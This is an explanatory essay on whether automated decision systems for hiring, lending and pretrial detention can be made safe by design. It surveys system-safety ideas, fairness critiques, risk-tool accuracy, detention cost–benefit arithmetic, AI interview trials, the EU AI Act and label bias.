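# Can AI for hiring, lending and criminal justice be made safe by design?

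## What "safe by design" means for decisions about people

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people, together with the rules and staff that turn its output into a decision. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and police and courts to decide whom to watch or detain. The developer builds or sells the system, and the deployer (an employer, lender, agency or court) uses it on people. Calling a system safe by design means claiming that choices made and safeguards built in before use can keep its harms acceptably low. Researchers disagree about what this standard covers and whether any automated decision system can meet it.

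### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender has already gathered records of past borrowers, including their incomes, debts, payment histories and whether they defaulted. Default is the target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, because the lender cares about profit. Proxies can also stand in for protected traits. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode carries a lot of information about race.

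*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two algorithms that people often conflate. The "trainer" searches old records for the rule that best predicts the target. That rule is the "screener", which scores each new applicant and is the only one of the two that applicants encounter. Most of the human choices go into the trainer, because people pick its target, records and inputs.

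Suppose a model estimates that a woman applying for a car loan has a 14% chance of default. The effect of that score depends on the lender's threshold, above which it treats applicants differently. This lender has chosen 12%, so the system flags her. A loan officer sees the flag and could override it, but doesn't. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, or goes without the car that would have got her to work. Kleinberg and colleagues call choices like this "screening decisions". Hiring and bail decisions work the same way, with job performance or flight risk in place of default.

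Now suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 would default if they got the loan. Sorting them by what the system did and what they would have done gives four groups, an arrangement known as a confusion matrix:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (correct flag) | 90 (false positive) |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negative) | 810 (correct pass) |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. The base rate, the share for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 10%. The system flags 150 applicants, of whom 60 would default and 90 would repay. The false positive rate is the share of the 900 good borrowers who are wrongly flagged, which is also 10%. The false positive share is those same 90 people as a percentage of all applicants, or 9%. The predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who would default, or 40%. A vendor who reports that nine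 in ten good borrowers pass and a critic who reports that most flagged applicants are good borrowers can therefore both be telling the truth.

Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, not where the threshold is set or what happens to people above it. The 90 false positives are the hardest group to observe, because a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

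The applicant can be harmed in three ways. The decision may be wrong, either through bad luck or because the score lacks validity, meaning evidence that it measures or predicts what the deployer uses it for. Errors may fall more heavily on her group than on others. Or she may be unable to contest the result because she isn't given a reason, can't see the data, or can't reach anyone with the power to change it.

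Fixing one of these harms can leave the others in place. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the investigation had found no racial gap. Equal error rates would still leave some defendants wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, and would not give them a way to appeal.

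### What engineers mean by safety

The idea of building safety in is older than computers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find an early form of it in factories, where owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers. They quote a 1915 text that instead recommends building the guard so that the worker physically cannot proceed without first taking the safe step. They consider it better still to have no point of hazard, which makes a structure "inherently safe". For the loan, a guard might be software that blocks a rejection until the officer has entered a reason and a route of appeal. Removing the hazard might mean making that decision without a score.

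*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who strongly influenced modern system safety. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A system can cause harm even when every part meets its specification. In this account, safety is emergent, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact, and the parts include people, rules and institutions as well as software. Engineers make a system safe by constraining those interactions. They look for hazards, which Leveson defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This definition is practical because a designer cannot control outside conditions but can often keep the system out of a hazardous state.

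Dobbe's example is predictive policing. Even if developers remove the measured bias from a model that forecasts crime, and no component fails, officers will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests then become training data for the next version.

Leveson holds that whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of it. Dobbe applies this list to the risk classification system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs to steer decisions, had no safeguards, and did not model what a false accusation does to a household. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled this, they could have written a constraint against unjustified accusations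 that included proper legal protection.

This diagnosis was made afterwards, so it is weaker evidence that a hazard analysis would have prevented the harm. An analysis can prevent harm only if someone with authority acts on it. Kroll and colleagues recall that engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

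### Safe according to whom?

People agree that a shuttle explosion is a loss, but they disagree about how many reliable borrowers a lender may refuse in order to avoid one default. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies system safety to social domains where such disputes are normal. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. More data can reduce the uncertainty but cannot create agreement on a standard.

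The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when the options matter about equally but differ in kind, so that neither is better and no common scale ranks them. Developers face such choices at four points. When specifying the system, they must include enough of the affected people to be legitimate and still reach a decision. When choosing features, they may leave out something that matters or encode something they shouldn't. When optimising, they have to check the system against both its specification and the setting where it will run. Once the system is running, people need either exit (the ability to leave) or voice (the ability to change it).

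The last of these matters most for hiring, lending and criminal justice. A loan applicant has little chance of exit if every lender buys similar scores, and a defendant has none, so both depend almost entirely on voice. For Dobbe and colleagues, that means channels for dissent throughout development, and they conclude that deliberation is both the goal of AI safety and the means to it. A lender might reply that it still has to set a score threshold by a deadline. The framework is conceptual and offers no rule for when deliberation has gone on long enough.

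An engineer might say that none of this is safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start with a definition dominant in industry: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has spread beyond this meaning, and they list biased decisions in hiring, lending and criminal justice among the additions. They decline to say whether the spread is good or bad, but they quote blunter critics. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said the declaration from a 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking charge of discrimination and layoffs.

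The complaint is partly right. If "safety" covers every value, the word doesn't help anyone trade one value against another, and Fearnley and Habli warn that blurred definitions let developers present general improvements in a model as gains in safety. But several of the harms here fit the narrow definition. Pretrial detention physically confines people. According to Dobbe, Dutch families lost homes and vehicles, and there were suicides. A rejected job application fits the definition less easily, and anyone who calls a hiring tool "safe" should explain which harm they mean.

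In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a particular context. Fearnley and Habli think a wider meaning of safety could improve safety cases by pushing their writers to name the harm and say for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. What counts as acceptable is still a value judgement, because there is no universal standard.

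### Inspect the algorithm, redesign the institution, or refuse

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the algorithm with the person it would replace. A manager who turns down a candidate may lie about the reason, or may not know it. They cite an experiment in which a stranger with five pages asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the stranger gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as for a real reason. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that reading an algorithm's code will not reveal what it does, but running it will. Anyone with access to a screening algorithm can rerun it with the candidate's gender changed, which nobody can do with a manager.

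US law forbids disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait. Some statutes also forbid disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more without adequate justification. In either kind of case, a court needs to know what caused a gap between groups. With an algorithm, the court can examine the chosen target, the inputs and the rule separately, and ask how much of the gap reflects disadvantages that predate the decision.

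A model may be able to correct for bias in ways that people cannot. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students. A model that is given applicants' race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. The gains could be large. In a simulation using New York bail data, detaining the riskiest defendants first reduced the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime.

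All of this depends on access to the systems and their training data. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component, including training data, and allow it to be examined. Without such safeguards, they say, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They are optimistic about what regulation could achieve, but current practice falls well short of that. As far as Narayanan is aware, vendors of automated hiring tools have never allowed independent audits of the tools' validity.

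Narayanan himself considers it "effectively a category error" to ask whether an algorithm is fair. A model's statistical properties, and the competing fairness formulas that measure them, are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, which includes the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. Narayanan calls this system an "algorithmic bureaucracy" and wants researchers to study how to design one.

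When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though the two groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. Judges in mostly white rural counties had loosened their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, a difference that an audit of the score alone would not have revealed.

Dobbe, who writes about safety, holds that technical choices about the model cannot safeguard a system by themselves, which is close to Narayanan's conclusion about fairness and justice. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) contrasts Leveson's lessons with the technical definitions that dominate AI safety more broadly. None of this guarantees that a well-designed institution will be safe, and Kroll and colleagues hold that organisations can reduce risk but never "solve" it.

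The wider view also has a drawback, since institutions are much harder to test than models. A regulator can rerun a screening tool overnight but can't do the same with a court. Narayanan also grants that the narrow approach did some good in a small number of cases. For example, British police changed a custody tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

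Others hold, on principle or on empirical grounds, that some of these systems should not exist. Narayanan reports the argument that jailing people for predicted crimes fails to respect them as responsible agents. Making the score more accurate would not answer this objection. On the empirical side, the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents rated even short stays as so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool can identify anyone who warrants detention. Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can predict individual outcomes well enough to act on the predictions.

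Dobbe and colleagues argue that the design process should keep open the option of not designing the system if dissent persists. They also leave open whether refusal alone leads to anything more just. That worry is fair, because without the software a judge or manager still has to make the decision, and Kleinberg and colleagues started from the problem that human decision-makers are opaque.

The later steps in building or buying a system test all three positions. If inspection is enough, audits should find faults, and fixing them should improve outcomes for the people affected. If the institution matters more, the same score should keep leading to different results depending on who uses it. No trial can settle the objection of principle, but trials can test the practical case for refusal. That case grows stronger whenever a careful, well-resourced effort still falls short, as happened in Amsterdam,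 where the city dropped a welfare-fraud model after a pilot.

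## Deciding whether to predict at all

Before choosing data or a vendor, a builder or buyer has to decide whether to base decisions on predictions about people at all. Not building the system is a design choice with its own drawbacks and alternatives, and it is easiest to make at the start. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), this choice also comes before any question of fairness because it concerns legitimacy, or whether a system should have power over people. Fairness concerns only how the system uses that power, so anyone who starts with fairness has tacitly accepted the power.

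### Seven objections, and what engineering can do about them

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a systematic case against building systems for predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that individual on the prediction. The definition covers COMPAS and models of loan default, but not programs that apply fixed eligibility rules for a benefit or forecasts of which streets need patrols. Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then checked each of eight consequential ones against seven objections.

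Engineers already know how to reduce some of these problems, such as a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the place where it is used. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent US pretrial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts that rely on the tool's thresholds detain too many people. A court with good local records can re-estimate the risks and change the threshold. Missing outcomes are harder to fix, because a lender would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default in order to find out whether it was right about them.

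Developers can also reduce gaming by relying on court records and dropping questions where a defendant can guess which answer helps. On the COMPAS questionnaire, for example, defendants say whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

The main obstacle to letting people challenge these systems' decisions is expense. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to challenge a decision in any of their eight cases, and they argue that an adequate one would undercut the savings that make these systems attractive. But a court or lender can meet this objection if it is willing to pay for staff and a simpler model.

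The objection that good predictions may not lead to good decisions is harder to answer. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying one doesn't change the weather, and Kleinberg and others have argued that some policy problems likewise need only a prediction. Bail, however, changes what happens to defendants. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely. Engineers can measure such effects with experiments, although a lender might wait years to see who defaults. People who ask which intervention works may also find that they don't need a risk score. For example, reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear.

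Better engineering cannot remove the other three objections. First, rearrest is not the same as reoffending, and nobody can record the crimes that police miss. Second, when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score that is calibrated for both (so that a predicted 10% risk comes true about 10% of the time) cannot also give them equal false positive rates. Third, some life events are very hard to predict, with or without machine learning.

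Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system they examined, 56 combinations in all. But many of these findings rest on research about similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis, often because developers have published so little. The flaws also vary in severity, which the count doesn't show. Judges and managers have most of the same flaws. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would fix the problems without causing other serious harm.

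Their argument about the burden of proof is more convincing. Now, critics have to show that a system is harmful, often without access to it. Wang and colleagues would presume each system illegitimate until its developer has answered their objections, and they offer 27 questions for this purpose. They would demand more when the decision-maker is a government rather than a firm, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of granting an opportunity. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions, while a private employer's choice of whom to interview meets fewer.

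### How well pretrial tools predict

For detention, a lot depends on how accurate the predictions are. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Instruments in that range rank pairs of defendants correctly about two times in three, which is clearly better than guessing, but a court can't tell from an AUC how many of the people flagged would have done anything.

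Consider 1,000 defendants, of whom 5% would be rearrested for a violent offence if released. A tool catches half of these 50 people and also flags 20% of the other 950:

| | Would be rearrested for violence | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 760 |

The tool flags 215 people and is right about 25 of them, a predictive value of about 12%. Its AUC is still near the top of the range in the review, at about 0.72 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. It classifies 78.5% of defendants correctly, but a rule that flags nobody would be correct 95% of the time, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against judging these tools by accuracy alone.

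The court could raise the threshold so that the tool flagged only 1% of the people who would not be rearrested. On the same bell-curve assumption, it would then flag about 13 defendants in total, three or four of them correctly. The predictive value would rise to about 27%, but the tool would miss more than 90% of the people who would be rearrested.

A better model may not help much. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and a simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older statistical methods at predicting crime. They suggest that the usual inputs, such as age, criminal history and pending charges, may contain few complex patterns. Machine learning tends to gain more from text, audio and video,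 so richer data might improve the predictions, but that would mean collecting much more information about people who have not been convicted.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Whether 25 correct flags justify 190 wrong ones depends on how bad detention is compared with the crime it prevents, which accuracy figures don't measure. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson start from US constitutional law, which allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. They read this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that because the law forbids punishment before trial, courts must count the harm to the detainee in full.

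A threshold follows from this. Let *D* be the harm that a period of detention does to the detainee, *C* the harm that a crime does to its victim, and *p* the probability that the person would commit the crime during that period if free. Detention then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *C*, and it does more good than harm only if

*p* × *C* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / *C*.

If detention is a tenth as bad as the crime it would prevent, a court needs a risk above 10% to justify it. Detention does no net good when the two are equally bad, even if the crime is certain. In the example above, about one flagged person in nine would be rearrested. Detaining the whole group would be justified only if each violent offence were at least 8.6 times as bad as one person's detention, even assuming that every offence would have happened during the time in jail.

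Stevenson and Mayson's survey estimates *D* / *C*. In an interview for UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson explains that respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim. They then chose between a jail term and a crime, such as a month in jail or a burglary, and the survey varied the jail term to find where their preference changed. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked respondents to imagine both experiences as their own because they expected them to care less about a stranger who had been arrested.

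The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had experienced jail or crime themselves or through a loved one.

By this measure, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one serious assault. Shortening the detention doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the required risk but also leaves less time for an assault to happen. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article for a general audience in The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson calculate that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in those two weeks.

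Existing tools fall far short of this. In a validation study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Stevenson and Mayson therefore reject existing tools as a basis for detention.

The 2.5% figure may be too low. Police don't make an arrest for every violent crime, and researchers can only observe rearrests among people who were free, so the figure may leave out defendants whom judges had jailed as dangerous. But even if the true rate were four times as high, a court would still have to jail ten people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

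The values are easier to dispute than the arithmetic. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious non-sexual assault, but not murder or rape, which a judge may fear most. People may also misjudge what a month in jail is like. Some readers will think harm to a person credibly accused of violence should count for less than harm to a potential victim, and Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong. But their result for a month's detention and a serious assault would reverse only if a court counted harm to the detainee at less than a fortieth of equal harm to the victim. They also set aside the risk that a defendant will flee, which is a separate legal ground for detention.

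### The case for predicting anyway

A judge who sets bail without a score is still guessing what the defendant will do, and Stevenson and Mayson's argument also counts against detention based on that guess. A court that rejects the software but keeps jailing the same number of people may not reduce the harm.

The New York bail simulation, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, suggests that a model could make these guesses much better than judges do. Narayanan quotes its findings that the model's ranking could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argued that the model would improve on current practice however society weighed safety against liberty.

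This is a strong argument. Close to half a million people are in US jails awaiting trial on any given day. If courts nationwide achieved even a quarter of the simulated reduction in jailing, about 50,000 fewer people would be in jail. The argument is also compatible with a very high threshold for detention, because a court could detain far fewer people and still use a model to help decide which ones.

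A simulation is nevertheless weaker evidence than a trial. The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from released defendants with similar records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may see things the records leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If judges jailed people for good reasons like these, the simulation would make releasing them look safer than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. The headline results are also weaker evidence about preventing violence than they seem, because "crime" in them mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

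The simulation also assumed that courts would follow the model. In practice judges often override risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that introducing them has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A trial that gave judges scores in a randomly chosen set of cases would measure the effect of the whole system, including the overrides.

### Interviews by AI

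In a large hiring experiment, an AI voice agent collected information about applicants but did not predict anything. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. The AI agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

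In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. In a follow-up survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group, although only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

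The AI interviews may have affected job offers by giving recruiters better information, since transcripts show that the AI covered more of the required topics. But part of the effect could have come from the reviewing process. Recruiters had conducted the interviews they reviewed in the human group but not in the AI group, and they knew which interviews the AI had conducted. The higher retention is more reassuring, because it doesn't depend on a recruiter's opinion of the interview. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

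This is good evidence for a design that automates the conversation and leaves the judgement to people, but only weak evidence about software that scores the answers. *Better Together* (2025) is more relevant to scoring. It reports two field experiments in which recruiters could use ratings from AI interviews when making shortlists. Candidates on these shortlists passed a later human interview at rates 17.5 to 20 percentage points higher than candidates chosen from résumés alone. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and passing an interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. The process saved the employer screening time but took up more of the applicants' time.

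### Selling scores without showing that they work

Many commercial tools score a candidate's personality or likely performance from a recorded video or a game. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scoring of recorded interviews as widely used. In one type of game, candidates inflate a virtual balloon and the software measures how long they wait before popping it. Narayanan sees little connection between such tasks and the skills jobs require.

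Journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, by digitally altering a recording of a candidate. The same performance scored much higher when they added glasses or a bookshelf in the background. A valid measure of someone's suitability for a job should not change much with such details, though the test doesn't prove that the rest of the score was meaningless. Narayanan attributes the higher scores to training data that probably contained little information about job skills and many superficial features that happened to correlate with what the tool was trained to predict.

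Wang and colleagues cite published AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue, a large seller of video assessments, which would compare well with the pretrial tools. But the company trains its models on people employers have already hired, so the figures may not hold for the full range of applicants. The outcomes the models predict also vary by job, from sales figures to client ratings of tutors, and student ratings of teachers are notoriously biased. An employer considering such a tool should ask for independent evidence that it works for the kind of job being filled.

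If no such evidence exists, the employer can decline to buy the tool with little loss in the quality of its hires. It still has to reduce hundreds of applications to a shortlist, and human interviewers may not be much better at this than the tool. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which the employer sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. Many employers would find a lottery hard to defend to applicants. But if a video score is close to random, a lottery gives similar results without requiring a video interview.

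### Where the law has already decided

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service for this purpose, and using them. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt among the traits that cannot support such a prediction by themselves.

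The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Because the ban concerns individuals, police can generally still forecast crime by location. The ban doesn't cover predictions of job performance or loan default. Crime prediction tools outside the ban can be legal if they meet the Act's other duties.

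A score based only on a person's age, postcode and answers to a personality questionnaire would therefore be illegal. A tool that also used evidence about a specific offence, and supported an officer's own assessment of that offence, probably would not be. The ban depends on what a prediction is based on and sets no minimum accuracy.

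## Choosing what to predict and what data to use

A predictive model needs recorded outcomes to learn from, but the outcome that matters is often not recorded. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but police records only show whom officers arrested. Employers want to know who will work well, but their files show whom managers hired. Lenders want to know who will repay, but some train models on which applicants their staff approved. A model trained on such records learns the habits of officers, managers and loan staff along with the behaviour of the people they judged. Statisticians call the mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one that matters "label bias", and it is present in the data before anyone trains a model.

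### Equal offending, unequal scores

Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, have 1,000 adults each. In both, 500 people never break the law and the other 500 each have an 80% chance of committing one offence in a given year, so 400 people offend. Police patrol Northside twice as heavily as Southside. They catch half of Northside's offenders but only a quarter of Southside's, so they make 200 arrests a year in Northside and 100 in Southside.

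A developer trains a model to predict next year's arrests from a person's neighbourhood and whether police arrested that person last year. With enough data, each score settles at the true arrest rate for people of that kind:

| | People | Would offend next year | Score (chance of arrest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, arrest last year | 200 | 80% | 40% |
| Southside, arrest last year | 100 | 80% | 20% |
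| Northside, no arrest | 800 | 30% | 15% |
| Southside, no arrest | 900 | 36% | 9% |

These scores predict arrest perfectly but crime poorly. Among people with an arrest, Northsiders score twice as high as Southsiders who are equally likely to offend. Among people without one, Northsiders score higher even though they are less likely to offend. Police catch a larger share of offenders in Northside, so a clean record there is better evidence of innocence. With a threshold of 13%, the system flags every adult in Northside and 100 in Southside.

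The developer could drop neighbourhood from the inputs. The score would then be 33% for anyone with an arrest and 12% for anyone without, and the same threshold would flag 200 people in Northside and 100 in Southside. This is much better, but Northside still has twice as many flags because arrest records reflect where police patrol.

An audit based on arrests would miss this. Police later arrest 40% of the flagged Northsiders and 20% of the flagged Southsiders, so the tool appears too lenient towards Northside. But its false positive rate, measured by actual offending, is 6.7% in Northside and 3.3% in Southside. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) makes the general point that a model that looks fair as a predictor of rearrest may be unfair as a predictor of reoffending.

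Real policing can be this uneven. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite research from Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also show that, broadly, a developer can predict the true outcome better by dropping an input that, after accounting for the other inputs, is positively related to the recorded outcome but negatively related to the true one. In the example above, neighbourhood meets this condition among people without an arrest.

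Nobody can check the condition directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real rearrest data on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but they had to simulate the offences. If neighbourhood strongly affects offending, leaving it out makes predictions worse, so a developer has to decide whether it does using evidence from outside the training data.

Predicting a narrower outcome can help. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), the bias in COMPAS comes from the human decision to use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and designers can instead choose arrests for violence, which are rarer but more meaningful. Someone likely to be rearrested for drug possession may be very unlikely to hurt anyone. But using only arrests for violence leaves fewer cases to learn from, and it misses many violent crimes. A 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics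 found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had reported it to the police.

Employers have similar choices. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) describe three targets for a model that screens résumés. It can predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, which copies the recruiter. It can predict who gets hired, counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Or it can predict who gets hired among the people the firm interviewed. The researchers chose the last because the other two treat the recruiter's decision as if it were correct. But hiring also depends on managers' discretion, as do performance ratings, the obvious alternative.

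### Outcomes nobody observes

Restricting the target to people the firm interviewed leaves a gap, because the firm never learns how the others would have done. This is the selective labels problem, and lenders have it too. In the earlier loan example, 100 of 1,000 applicants would default and the lender flags 150. If it rejects all 150, its records will cover 850 borrowers with a default rate of 4.7%, less than half the true rate among applicants. The lender also can't use these records to correct a prejudice, because if it turns down every taxi driver, it will never collect evidence that taxi drivers repay.

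Lenders call the methods for filling this gap reject inference. The crudest is to assume that everyone rejected would have defaulted, which builds the old decisions into the new model. A better method is reweighting, where a lender that approved only one in ten applicants of a certain kind counts each approved borrower ten times. This has the same weakness as the New York bail simulation. If staff turned people down for good reasons that the records leave out, those people will look safer than they are.

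People missing from the data can sometimes be found in other records. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, followed rejected US mortgage applicants through their other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, so it is a reasonable substitute for the missing mortgage outcome. But this method requires credit bureau data and doesn't work for people who have no other loans.

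The cleanest remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. Suppose the lender in the example approves 15 of its 150 rejected applicants, and about six default. If each default costs $5,000 and each good loan earns $1,000, the experiment loses $21,000 for every 1,000 applicants. Fifteen loans are also too few for a precise estimate. To estimate a 40% default rate to within about ten percentage points, the lender needs roughly 90 loans, or six rounds at a total loss of $126,000, and then has to wait for the loans to run. Defaulting also hurts the borrowers.

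For a large lender, approving some applicants it would normally reject to see whether they repay may be cheap compared with turning away good customers for years. A court can't reasonably release defendants it believes to be violent to improve its data. It can learn something by comparing lenient and strict judges, but only about the borderline defendants on whom those judges disagree.

### Interviewing people in order to learn

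Random approval wastes effort on cases the decision-maker already understands. Li and colleagues tested a more selective approach on data from a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

Their standard model estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picks the highest. It had an AUC of 0.64 among people the company had interviewed. The alternative, an "upper confidence bound" algorithm, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

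score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × *B*

Here *B* measures how unusual the applicant is compared with the people in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a familiar background, a predicted chance of 25% and a bonus of 5 points, while another has an unfamiliar background, a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of 15. The algorithm interviews the second, whose score is 35, compared with 30 for the first. If several applicants like the second do badly, the predictions for similar applicants fall. The bonus shrinks whether they do well or badly, because the training data now includes more applicants of that kind.

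Li and colleagues trained both models on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company had interviewed, then ran them on all 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating after every 100 applicants:

| | Company's recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
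| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters on hiring, but the standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants by more than half. The exploring model's gain was five percentage points smaller, but it raised that share well above the 13% of applicants who were Black or Hispanic. Asian applicants' share fell from 57% to 43%, which accounted for most of the change. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the exploring model still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. This matters to US employers because using race as an input exposes them to claims of disparate treatment.

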